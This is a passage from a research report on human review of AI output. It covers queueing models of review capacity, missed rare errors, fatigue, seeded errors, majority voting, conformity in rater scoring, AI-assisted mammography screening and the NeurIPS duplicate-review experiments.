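AI drafts also raise the person's maximum output from one task an hour to 1.25. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, the queue grows forever when the person does every task by hand. Sending at least 46% of tasks through AI would prevent this. A company with far more work than staff might reasonably accept longer waits in exchange for the added capacity.

The size of the wedge depends on how the team handles rework. If the reviewer can pause a repair whenever a new draft arrives, new drafts wait less than two minutes on average in the example, though repairs take longer. That would suit a report that needs correcting, but not faulty code that is already harming customers. The wedge matters most for a lone expert or a small group. Bartolucci and Vivo treat a team as a single fast worker, so one large repair occupies everybody, whereas in a real team of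 100 it would usually occupy one person.

More careful checking can also shorten the queue. If reviewers spent 30 minutes on each draft instead of 18, and this reduced escaped errors from 5% to 2%, average effort would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 hours and the wait from 2.25 to 0.94 hours. A manager who looked only at review speed would just see that reviewers had become slower. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following tasks after approval and recording any work they cause later. If customers or another department fix the errors, AI will look more efficient than it is.

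### Why busy reviewers may check less

Reviewers rarely give every draft the same attention. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Each hour of review has a cost θ, because other tasks have to wait. An escaped error costs K. The reviewer chooses the review time r that makes

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

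as small as possible. The result is that the reviewer checks a draft only if π is above θ / (κK), and then spends

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ / θ)

hours on it. As the queue grows, θ rises and the reviewer passes more drafts unchecked. With K = 10 and κ = 2, a rise in θ from 1 to 4 lifts the threshold from 5% to 20%. Even a draft with a 50% chance of error gets only 27 minutes of attention instead of 69.

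Bartolucci and Vivo also consider the case where risky drafts become more common but the total number of drafts stays the same. Risky drafts take longer to review, so the queue grows and each check causes more delay. In their illustration, the probability of error above which reviewers check a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers would then pass a draft with a 25% chance of error unchecked, even though drafts as a whole had become riskier. A diligent, attentive reviewer would also do this if they weighed each check against the delay it causes.

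This conclusion depends heavily on who pays for mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo keep K fixed as the queue grows. But if errors come back to the same team, part of K is reviewer time, which also becomes more costly as the queue lengthens. Replacing K with K₀ + θF, where K₀ covers all other harm, changes the threshold to

θ / (κ(K₀ + θF))

which can never exceed 1 / (κF). With κ = 2 and ten hours of rework, the reviewer should check every draft that has more than a 5% chance of error, however long the queue. The case for skipping checks is much stronger for a team whose mistakes fall on customers or on another department.

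### Models built for content moderation

Social media companies run some of the largest review queues, and researchers have built models of them that relax some of the assumptions above. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its human review. According to the paper, standard formulas did not fit because arrivals and review speeds changed over time, and the company did not always have enough reviewers for the incoming work. The harm from a delay also depended on how many people would see a post and on its severity, which was unknown until someone reviewed it.

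QUEST instead replays historical records. It uses each past job's arrival, review time and movement between queues, along with reviewers' logged-in hours and the kinds of work they could do. Managers can then test a change without applying it to the live queues. Live experiments are difficult because many reviewers serve several queues, so a change to one queue affects others.

In one test, the simulator moved a small queue to reviewers in Texas. Their workload rose from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available, raising utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. This 3% increase in workload made the average time from arrival to decision seven times as long, up from 189 seconds to 1,343. The formula for a lone reviewer predicts roughly a ninefold rise, so it describes the pattern well even though it fits few of the details.

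Another test compared two ways of dividing reviewers among 51 queues in three groups. Under strict ranking, reviewers finished all available work in one group before moving to the next. The alternative gave 60% of assignments to the first and third groups combined, which contained most of the valuable work. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, but the 60% rule did better with more reviewers because it let them reach valuable items in the third group.

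QUEST relies on some uncertain measurements. Makhijani and colleagues describe using gaps in mouse and keyboard activity to estimate when reviewers are inactive, so careful reading could be counted as a break. The simulator also keeps the distribution of review times roughly the same when it adds jobs or removes reviewers, so simulated reviewers don't hurry when the queue grows.

QUEST tests rules that managers propose, whereas *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) derives a rule for which posts to send to people. Platforms often send a post to review when a classifier's score falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng argue that the limits should depend on the queue. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the estimated harm from leaving it to AI is large enough to justify the extra delay, given how many similar posts are already waiting.

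They tested this with two kinds of simulated post, one usually harmless and the other almost equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The number of reviewers alternated between nine for 4,000 time steps and two for the next 1,000. On average, they could review about 63% of posts. The queue-aware rule performed close to an idealised benchmark, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty. The gap grew the longer posts stayed in circulation.

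In another simulation, the AI had to learn from the reviewers' verdicts. A rule that simply gave uncertain posts the benefit of the doubt when choosing what to review never sent one kind of post to a person, so the AI never learned that 95% of those posts were harmful. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by setting aside a little review time for posts whose verdicts would help the AI learn. A company that cuts review to shorten its queue may also lose such verdicts, and the resulting errors would not show up in waiting times.

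Lykouris and Weng also argue against giving every type of post its own queue, because software can distinguish a huge number of types. They instead group posts that take about the same time to review. This resembles the argument for pooling, although their model omits language barriers and differences in skill between reviewers.

Classifiers also affect the order in which people review posts. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies what happens when a classifier puts posts in the wrong category. Under a common rule, each category's priority is the harm from a little more delay multiplied by the speed of review, and reviewers start with the highest-priority category. If a classifier labels 100 posts as toxic and only 60 of them are, that rule treats all 100 as urgent. Lee and colleagues instead adjust each category's urgency for the classifier's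 known error rates. If a toxic post has an urgency of 10 and a harmless one has an urgency of 1, the urgency of those 100 posts is set at 6.4 instead of 10.

The simulation used real online comments in ten categories and a classifier that was 88% accurate overall but only 55% accurate in its worst category. Some mistakes still caused harm after the adjustment, so the simulation compared each method with a scheduler that knew every post's true category. The adjusted rule came about 30% closer to that ideal than the ordinary rule did. Classifiers with similar accuracy differed by up to 15–20% in the harm their delays caused, and a less accurate classifier sometimes caused less harm.

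Lee and colleagues assume that each reviewer has a personal queue and that the platform assigns posts to reviewers at random, to share out distressing work fairly. This loses the benefits of pooling, so at 99% utilisation posts would face the same long waits with 10,000 reviewers as with one. The assumption doesn't hold everywhere, since Facebook's system, as Makhijani and colleagues describe it, lets reviewers take work from shared queues.

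These studies treat an item's review time as a property of the item or its category. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025) models radiologists who read scans after AI has sorted them, and it allows review speed to depend on whether the AI was right. The same assumption seems sensible for AI drafts, since confirming a correct answer may take much less time than working out why a plausible one is wrong.

### How people respond to a growing queue

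People often change their pace when work piles up. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, analysed hospital records on heart and chest surgery and on staff who move patients around the building. A 10% rise in load was associated with surgery patients leaving two days earlier. A 20% rise shortened each transfer by 30 seconds. The faster pace did not last when the heavy load continued.

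If a reviewer at 95% utilisation works even 5% faster, the average wait falls by more than half. A manager would see the shorter queue at once, but might not learn about any extra errors the reviewer missed for months.

People can speed up only so much. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* reports an N-shaped relationship between hospital occupancy and length of stay. As a hospital fills, stays lengthen, then shorten, then lengthen again once staff can no longer make up for the load by working harder. The study estimates that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months. For review teams, this suggests that simple queueing formulas may overestimate delays at moderately high loads and underestimate them at extreme ones.

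Some of the extra speed may come from doing parts of the job less thoroughly. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that overworked doctors in a trauma department generated less revenue per patient because fewer of their patients received a "high-severity" status, which increases what a hospital is paid. One likely explanation is that busy doctors completed their paperwork less carefully. Similarly, a busy moderator might still reach a verdict but not look up the context.

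Hospitals differ from review teams because a doctor can shorten a patient's stay by discharging the patient sooner, which is a different decision from working faster. Review items are also shorter and more repetitive than hospital cases, so laboratory experiments on hurry and fatigue are a better guide to how many errors reviewers make. The hospital studies mainly show that planners should not treat working speed as fixed.

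### Error and team size

None of these models includes an error rate that changes with the number of reviewers. Lykouris and Weng assume that human verdicts are perfect, and Lee and colleagues assume that review reveals the true category. Bartolucci and Vivo allow reviewers to miss errors, but the number a reviewer misses depends on review time and skill, not on how many other reviewers there are. QUEST takes its verdicts from past records, and the square-root rule doesn't include verdicts.

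This omission may make large pools look better than they are. Merging 50 pools into one saves about 6% of the workforce if nothing else changes. But in the earlier example, reviewers in a team of 2,000 spent more than 5% of their day reading notes about new cases. A merged team that shared every such note could lose most of what it gained from pooling. Keeping separate queues and precedents for each language would require more spare reviewers but less reading.

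Inconsistent verdicts can also lengthen the queue, because more people may appeal if a team grows and its reviewers' standards diverge. In one hypothetical case, a reviewer spends 90% of the available time on first reviews, and items wait about nine times as long as a review takes. If 5% of items came back for a second review of the same length, utilisation would rise to 94.5% and the wait to about 17 times the length of a review, even with no reviewer working more slowly.

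## Experiments on reviewer speed, fatigue and second opinions

Queueing models mostly take a reviewer's accuracy as given. Psychologists have measured it, usually by asking people to find targets in pictures, and a few recent studies have tested people who check AI output. In these experiments, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so review may not get easier as AI improves. A second reviewer can catch some of the missed errors, but only if that person is likely to notice what the first one overlooked.

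### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists call the share of items that contain a target the target's *prevalence*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied prevalence in a simplified baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their miss rates. In another version, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people looked for guns and knives and saw 20 threats among either 40 bags or 1,000.

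Professionals are also affected. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the additions over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans in the queue showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in one session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

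The largest dataset comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of its players' searches, and *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports how detection varied with how often each illegal item appeared.

| Search task | Misses when targets were common | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
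| Simplified baggage search | 7% (prevalence 50%) | 30% (prevalence 1%) |
| Guns and knives in bags | About 20% (50%) | About 40% (2%) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (50%) | 30% (about 1%) |
| Airport Scanner | 8% (items above 1%) | 73% (items below 0.15%) |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the later laboratory session, at least one radiologist found each of those 15, and seven were found by all six, so the cancers were visible to experts who were looking for them. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, the criterion c was higher in the clinic (0.16) than in the laboratory (about −0.28), so the radiologists needed more evidence before they flagged a scan. Their sensitivity, d′, was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8, which would mean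 that they were worse there at telling scans with cancer from scans without it.

A clinic differs from a laboratory in more than prevalence, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which change matters more. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller for two reasons. The largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

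Feedback made the shift larger. When people are told after every item whether they were right, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find, and they come to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such prompt feedback, so some laboratory figures may overstate how much the rarity of errors affects them.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect on judgments of degree. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, people began to count milder cases as belonging to it. A moderator who sees fewer abusive posts might likewise start to remove posts that are merely rude. Reviewers of AI answers face both kinds of task, since spotting a false statistic is more like searching for a hidden weapon, and deciding whether an answer is too condescending requires a judgment of degree. If the AI system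 improves, the same reviewer could therefore miss a larger share of false statistics and object to more harmless remarks.

People don't miss more targets in every task when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But the effect does appear in tasks that require more than looking. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to find a letter on one of the sides, which is a little closer to a reviewer's work of opening files and following references. They missed targets more often at 10% prevalence than at 50%, though they were no quicker to conclude that a target was absent.

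### Reviewing a better AI system

Suppose an AI system improves so that 100 of every 10,000 answers are bad instead of 5,000. At the miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' 2005 experiment, reviewers would miss 350 of the 5,000 bad answers before the improvement and 30 of the 100 after it. The system's errors would fall by a factor of 50, but the errors that reach users would fall by a factor of only about 12. Reviewers would also have to read about 143 answers for each error they caught, up from about two.

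Users are still much better off with the improved system, but human review adds less to its safety than a test on error-filled samples would suggest. A company may find that its reviewers catch 93% of errors in a test set where half the items are bad, then rely on them in daily work, where they catch only 70%. Reviewers could miss an even larger share of particular kinds of error, because each kind may be far rarer than errors as a whole. The Airport Scanner players had 78 illegal items to look for, and 30 of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

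Careful review also becomes harder to justify on cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out a case in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and an escaped error costs ten hours. Full checking then pays only if more than

27 / 600 = 4.5%

of drafts contain an error. If an escaped error cost 1,000 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.045%. This is much the same choice that reviewers face in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, but here it arises even without a queue.

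*Counting the Bandages* tested these predictions on an AI reviewer that was told how often drafts contained errors. The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but not in the way the model predicted. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, who usually have to guess the error rate from what they have seen so far.

### Hurry and wandering attention

Evidence on time pressure is thin. Caruso and colleagues compared searches with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds, and found no significant difference in how much the rarity of targets affected people. Hurrying could still be harmful, because deadlines could cause as many extra misses when targets are common as when they are rare. Experiments with strict deadlines also tend to use simpler pictures. Making people wait before they could answer reduced the effect of rarity in some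 experiments, but the effect persisted in others.

*Counting the Bandages* varied how many figures an AI reviewer could look up in company accounts when checking each of 25 flawed drafts. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup caught far more errors than each later one because the reviewer was about twice as likely as a random choice to pick the faulty line. Each additional lookup caught another 8 or 9% of the errors. A brief check can therefore be worthwhile, but the reviewer in this experiment needed the full check to find every error.

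Boredom may cause people to miss more targets than hurrying does. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets.

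The experimenters randomly assigned the prevalence of targets but could not assign daydreaming, so something else might have caused both the daydreaming and the misses. Their explanation is also compatible with the shift that Caruso and colleagues found, because a distracted person who answers "absent" by default will look, in the statistics, like someone who is reluctant to report a target. If people miss errors because they expect none, a manager can try to change that expectation, but shorter sessions or more varied work might help more if they have stopped paying attention.

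People who check AI output also seem to tire. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied the checking of long research reports written by AI, which can contain hundreds of claims, some of which take hours to verify. In a pilot, annotators stayed focused for the first several claims and then did worse as the session went on. The researchers observed this themselves but published no figures and had no comparison group. In response, they gave experts only 40 claims from each report, chosen for importance and risk. This keeps reviewers fresher but leaves most of the report unchecked.

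### Seeded errors and other remedies

Attempts to help people find rare targets have often failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven changes, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only interrupting the ordinary work with short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback increased detection. It also increased false alarms.

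Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether seeded errors could have the same effect. They had 102 students search 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target, with and without 50 extra trials that gave feedback. For about half of the students, the extra trials all contained a target and were scattered through the session. Students found more of the real targets with the extra trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

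The benefit depended on which targets the experimenters seeded. When people had to look for two different letters, the extra trials mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those trials. Later experiments suggested that seeding works by making that kind of target seem more common, not through the feedback. A company that seeds AI answers with invented citations might therefore improve its reviewers' ability to spot invented citations but not faulty arithmetic.

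Seeding also takes up reviewers' time. In this experiment, a sixth of the searches produced no useful verdict on a real item. Seeding is not clearly better than a second reader, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states in its title that inserting catch trials "Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening". Seeded errors are still useful for measuring misses, as in Evans and colleagues' study.

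*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The researchers kept the share of images with abnormal blood cells at 20% but varied it among the practice images that came with feedback. People missed fewer abnormal cells when the practice images were balanced, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Adjusting those probabilities afterwards further improved the labels and made an AI model trained on them more reliable. A company could adopt these changes without hiring anyone.

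### Do people defer to AI?

AI output often includes arguments for its own correctness, a problem that baggage screeners usually don't face. In one experiment, researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the doctors who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to a summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The doctors were about as likely to notice missing information as false information. These figures alone don't show whether they trusted the drafts too much or simply read them quickly.

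Huang and colleagues' main study can separate good use of AI advice from bad. They recruited PhD students to check AI-written reports on topics in which the students had published. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers, most of them altered to contain an error. The experts first judged the claims without an AI verdict and were right on 60.8%, barely better than a coin toss if the choice is between supported and unsupported. They then saw an AI system's verdict and reasons, and could change their minds. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

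| Expert's first verdict | AI's verdict | Claims | Expert right after seeing the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and they usually accepted the correction when the AI was right and they were wrong. After this round their accuracy was about 80%, higher than both their own first score and the AI's 73%. It reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger AI systems. The three later rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first.

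This is encouraging evidence for having people judge between competing arguments, but the conditions were unusually good. The experts knew that both they and the AI could be wrong, and their full pay depended on passing hidden checks. Errors were also common, since about 40% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. With 15 reports and three per expert, there were probably only about five experts. No group reconsidered its answers without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. On the 16 claims where the expert and the first AI system were both wrong, the expert stayed wrong in that round. Later rounds, with stronger AI systems, corrected at least three of those claims.

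### What majority votes can and cannot fix

Redundancy looks very powerful if reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose that three reviewers are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Three reviewers thus reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that every reviewer has the same blind spot, covering 5% of items, and gets all of those wrong. Each reviewer still errs on 10% of items overall, so the error rate e on the remaining 95% satisfies

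0.05 + 0.95e = 0.10

which makes e about 5.3%. On those items, a majority of three is wrong 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.8%, of the time. The overall error rate is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058

| Reviewers | Error if mistakes are independent | Error with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, a third reviewer still helps, but an eleventh adds almost nothing. A manager who looked only at agreement would not notice the blind spot, because the reviewers agree on the items they all get wrong.

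The voting rule also matters when bad items are rare. Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 30% of bad items and reject 10% of good ones, and 100 of 10,000 items are bad. A majority vote would let about 22 bad items through and reject about 277 good ones. Rejecting an item whenever anyone objects would let only about three bad items through but reject almost 2,700 good ones. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms if each leads to a quick second scan, but a social media company could face many more appeals.

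How independent real mistakes are depends on their cause. Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that people miss 5 to 10% of targets in simple searches for a T among Ls, largely at random. Missing a target once tended not to change a person's chance of missing it when they searched the same picture again. A second look should therefore help a lot with these misses, even if the same person takes it. But Becker and colleagues note that studies of two people searching for rare targets have had mixed results on whether the second person reduces the effect of rarity. Both people know that targets are rare, and each may expect the other to find them.

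Omissions can escape review even when several AI systems check the same paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the reviewers caught 93, though Litvak did not measure how many false alarms combining them would produce. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

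*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes, and giving the system more votes did not fix it. The doctors who reviewed patient messages missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. If that difference holds for other tasks, a person and an AI system will make a better pair than two copies of the same AI system. The evidence is weak so far because the doctors and the AI systems worked on different material.

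### When second opinions follow the first

Reviewers can also lose their independence by copying one another. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first annotator or settled on the same superficial reading. For example, a specialist in one branch of language-model research could struggle with a report on another branch. The researchers warn that such deference can raise agreement without making the verdicts more correct. As with tiredness, they observed this in the pilot rather than testing it in an experiment, and they published no figures for it.

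Suppose two reviewers work independently and are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. They agree on 82% of items and are both wrong on 1%. If the second reviewer instead copies the first half the time, each is still right 90% of the time, but they agree on 91% of items and are both wrong on 5.5%. A team that sends only disagreements to an expert would then miss more than five times as many errors, and the higher agreement rate would look like improved consistency.

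Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided prevents direct copying. Venire, a tool for volunteer moderators on Reddit, hides votes this way. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) designed it to reduce the work that second opinions require. It gives most posts to one moderator and recommends a panel for posts on which it predicts disagreement. Their paper, *Venire*, cites an earlier study in which two moderators from the same team disagreed on 23% of comments.

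Koshy and colleagues tested the idea with simulations based on ratings from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One dataset had 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. The simulation used one person's rating as the first verdict and chose some comments for a panel. For those, it drew a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. It compared the result with the majority of all five ratings.

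Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a smaller dataset, where crowdworkers applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness, about 60% had to go to a panel to achieve this. The share that needs a panel therefore varies a lot with the task and the amount of data.

The software worked much better when it chose comments where the first verdict differed from what it predicted most people would say. Choosing the comments most likely to divide people did not improve consistency, because when opinion is split almost evenly, a second or third person is nearly as likely to support the minority as the majority. A review team could use the first method to find probable slips by individual reviewers, and leave evenly divided cases to whoever writes the rules.

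These simulations treat the majority view as the right answer, so they can't reveal a blind spot that most people share. Six real moderators tried the tool for about 20 minutes each while describing their thoughts, and most said its predictions influenced whether they asked for a panel. No live trial tested whether panels would improve decisions or simply delay them.

### Scoring reviewers by agreement

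Many organisations check their reviewers by comparing them with their peers, which gives reviewers a reason to guess what others will say. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Community Notes, where volunteers on X write and rate notes that add context to posts. In September 2022, X began scoring raters by how often their ratings matched a note's final outcome. New contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes.

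The researchers model a contributor's rating as

rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

where ρ is the weight that the person gives to their own view. If someone would privately rate a note 0.2 out of 1, expects a consensus of 0.8 and weighs the two equally, they will report 0.5. The model assumes that people conform more on controversial notes, where independent opinions would be most useful.

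The records fit this account. X's system places raters on a scale according to whose notes they tend to favour, which mostly reflects ideology. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Existing users moved more than newcomers, so new raters probably don't explain the whole shift. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

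This is a before-and-after comparison rather than an experiment, because X did not assign the scoring rule to a random subset of contributors. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. The study does not measure whether ratings became less accurate, since many notes have no agreed right answer. Paid reviewers could respond more strongly if their income depends on their score, or less strongly if they seldom learn what their colleagues decided.

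Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent with their own past behaviour, even if they disagree with the majority. In tests on later data, this reduced the median error in predicting ratings by 28%, but the average error by only about 6%. Scoring reviewers of AI output on seeded errors would be a simpler way to avoid rewarding conformity, at least where a company can create items with known answers.

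### Replacing the second reader with AI

The strongest trial of machine help in a large review system comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists routinely read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported screening with routine double reading. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, so the share of cancers missed fell by about a quarter. It produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. If radiologists spent all the time saved on more scans, the same staff could read almost 80% more.

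Parts of this result should apply to AI output. The trial tested the whole process at the prevalence radiologists face in practice, unlike a test with errors planted in half the items. It also shows that a review organisation can reduce human effort and misses at the same time, so more human readings per item aren't always safer. Companies that review AI answers could run similar trials by randomly assigning items to two human reviewers or to one with AI support.

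The outcome would be harder to measure in a trial of human review of AI-written reports. A missed cancer often shows up later as a diagnosis between screenings, and the researchers could count those cases. They were 12% less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. A wrong claim in an AI-written report may never be noticed, so a trial would need experts to recheck a large random sample of approved items, including many that looked fine.

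The AI in the Swedish trial also had no part in producing the scans it read. If one language model writes a contract and a similar model checks it, both may overlook the same missing clause, and the human reviewer may be the only one likely to notice. Mammograms also change little from year to year, whereas a new model can make different mistakes from its predecessor. A trial of AI-assisted review could therefore be out of date within months, and companies would have to keep testing.

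## Duplicate-review experiments at growing conferences

Machine-learning conferences allow a cleaner test of whether reviewers become less consistent as their organisation grows than companies do, because a growing company usually changes its items, rules and staff at the same time. Conference reviewers do much the same job every year, reading research papers and recommending which ones to accept, and the largest conferences have grown several-fold within a decade. One of them, NeurIPS, has twice sent a random sample of papers to two separate committees. The committees often disagreed, but about as often when the conference was small as when it was more than five times the size. The experiments therefore do not support models in which consistency falls as a team grows.

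### The two NeurIPS experiments

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014. They chose about 170 papers at random, split the reviewers randomly into two groups and had both groups review each paper. At least three reviewers read each copy, and an area chair, a more senior researcher, oversaw the discussion. The process finished for 166 of the papers.

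In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a tenth of that year's papers, as described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided these people at random between two copies of the paper. The submitting authors knew about the duplicates, but the committees did not. The chairs asked the authors to answer each set of reviews separately.

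| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Reviewers | 1,474 | More than 8,000 |
| Duplicated papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580, including 118 that authors withdrew |
| Papers on which committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

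The last two rows are based on the same verdicts. In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 of the duplicated papers, or 401 acceptances in all. In 203 of those cases, the other committee rejected the paper. That is about half of the acceptances but less than a quarter of the papers, because both committees rejected most papers. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35% of them.

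### Did consistency change with size?

The committees seem to have agreed slightly more in 2021, but the two disagreement rates don't cover quite the same kinds of paper. The 2021 figure counts all 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements. The 2014 figure leaves out the four papers that did not finish the process. Without the withdrawn papers, the disagreement rate for 2021 is

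203 / 764 = 26.6%

The acceptance rate is then 26.2% in both years. This makes the comparison fairer, since the disagreement expected by chance depends on the acceptance rate. Kappa is 0.33 for 2014 and 0.31 for 2021.

The experiments can rule out a large loss of consistency, but the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change. A rough 95% interval for the change in disagreement runs from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 8. The share of acceptances that a second committee would have upheld is even less certain. Cortes and Lawrence estimate it at between 38% and 62%.

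NeurIPS also recruited reviewers about as fast as papers arrived, so a typical reviewer still read only four or five. The number of reviews per paper may have risen slightly, from about 3.6 to 3.9, which could hide a small decline in the reliability of individual reviewers. By 2021 the conference had 708 area chairs and 95 senior area chairs, whose duties included calibrating decisions. Because each person's load stayed about the same as the organisation grew, the experiments don't show what happens when reviewers are overloaded.

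Some later papers nevertheless cite the 2021 experiment as evidence that growth made decisions more arbitrary. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists it as earlier work on "scale-driven arbitrariness". Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of this, and their first account, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, reported no detectable change in noise. They did conclude that decisions would become more arbitrary if the conference became much more selective. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that committees chose for talks and "spotlights", about 3% of the total, the two committees would have picked 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three.

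### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, and the smallest was for reviewer leniency. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers removes only that part. About half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

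In 2021, area chairs and senior area chairs gave feedback on 99 of the 203 papers that split the committees. They described the paper as borderline in 48% of their answers and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. But some disagreements arose because one committee overlooked an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other found. In 24 cases each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so even full agreement within a small group is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

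Agreement was worse on rare problems. The two sets of committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, but only three papers were on both lists, for a kappa of about 0.11. Reviewers were unsure what to flag, so clearer rules might have helped. Still, for a company that relies on reviewers to notice rare and dangerous AI outputs, this result is probably more worrying than the disagreement about which papers to accept.

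Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citation counts seven years later. Among accepted papers, they found no detectable correlation (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but positive (0.22). Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

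### What ICLR's public scores add

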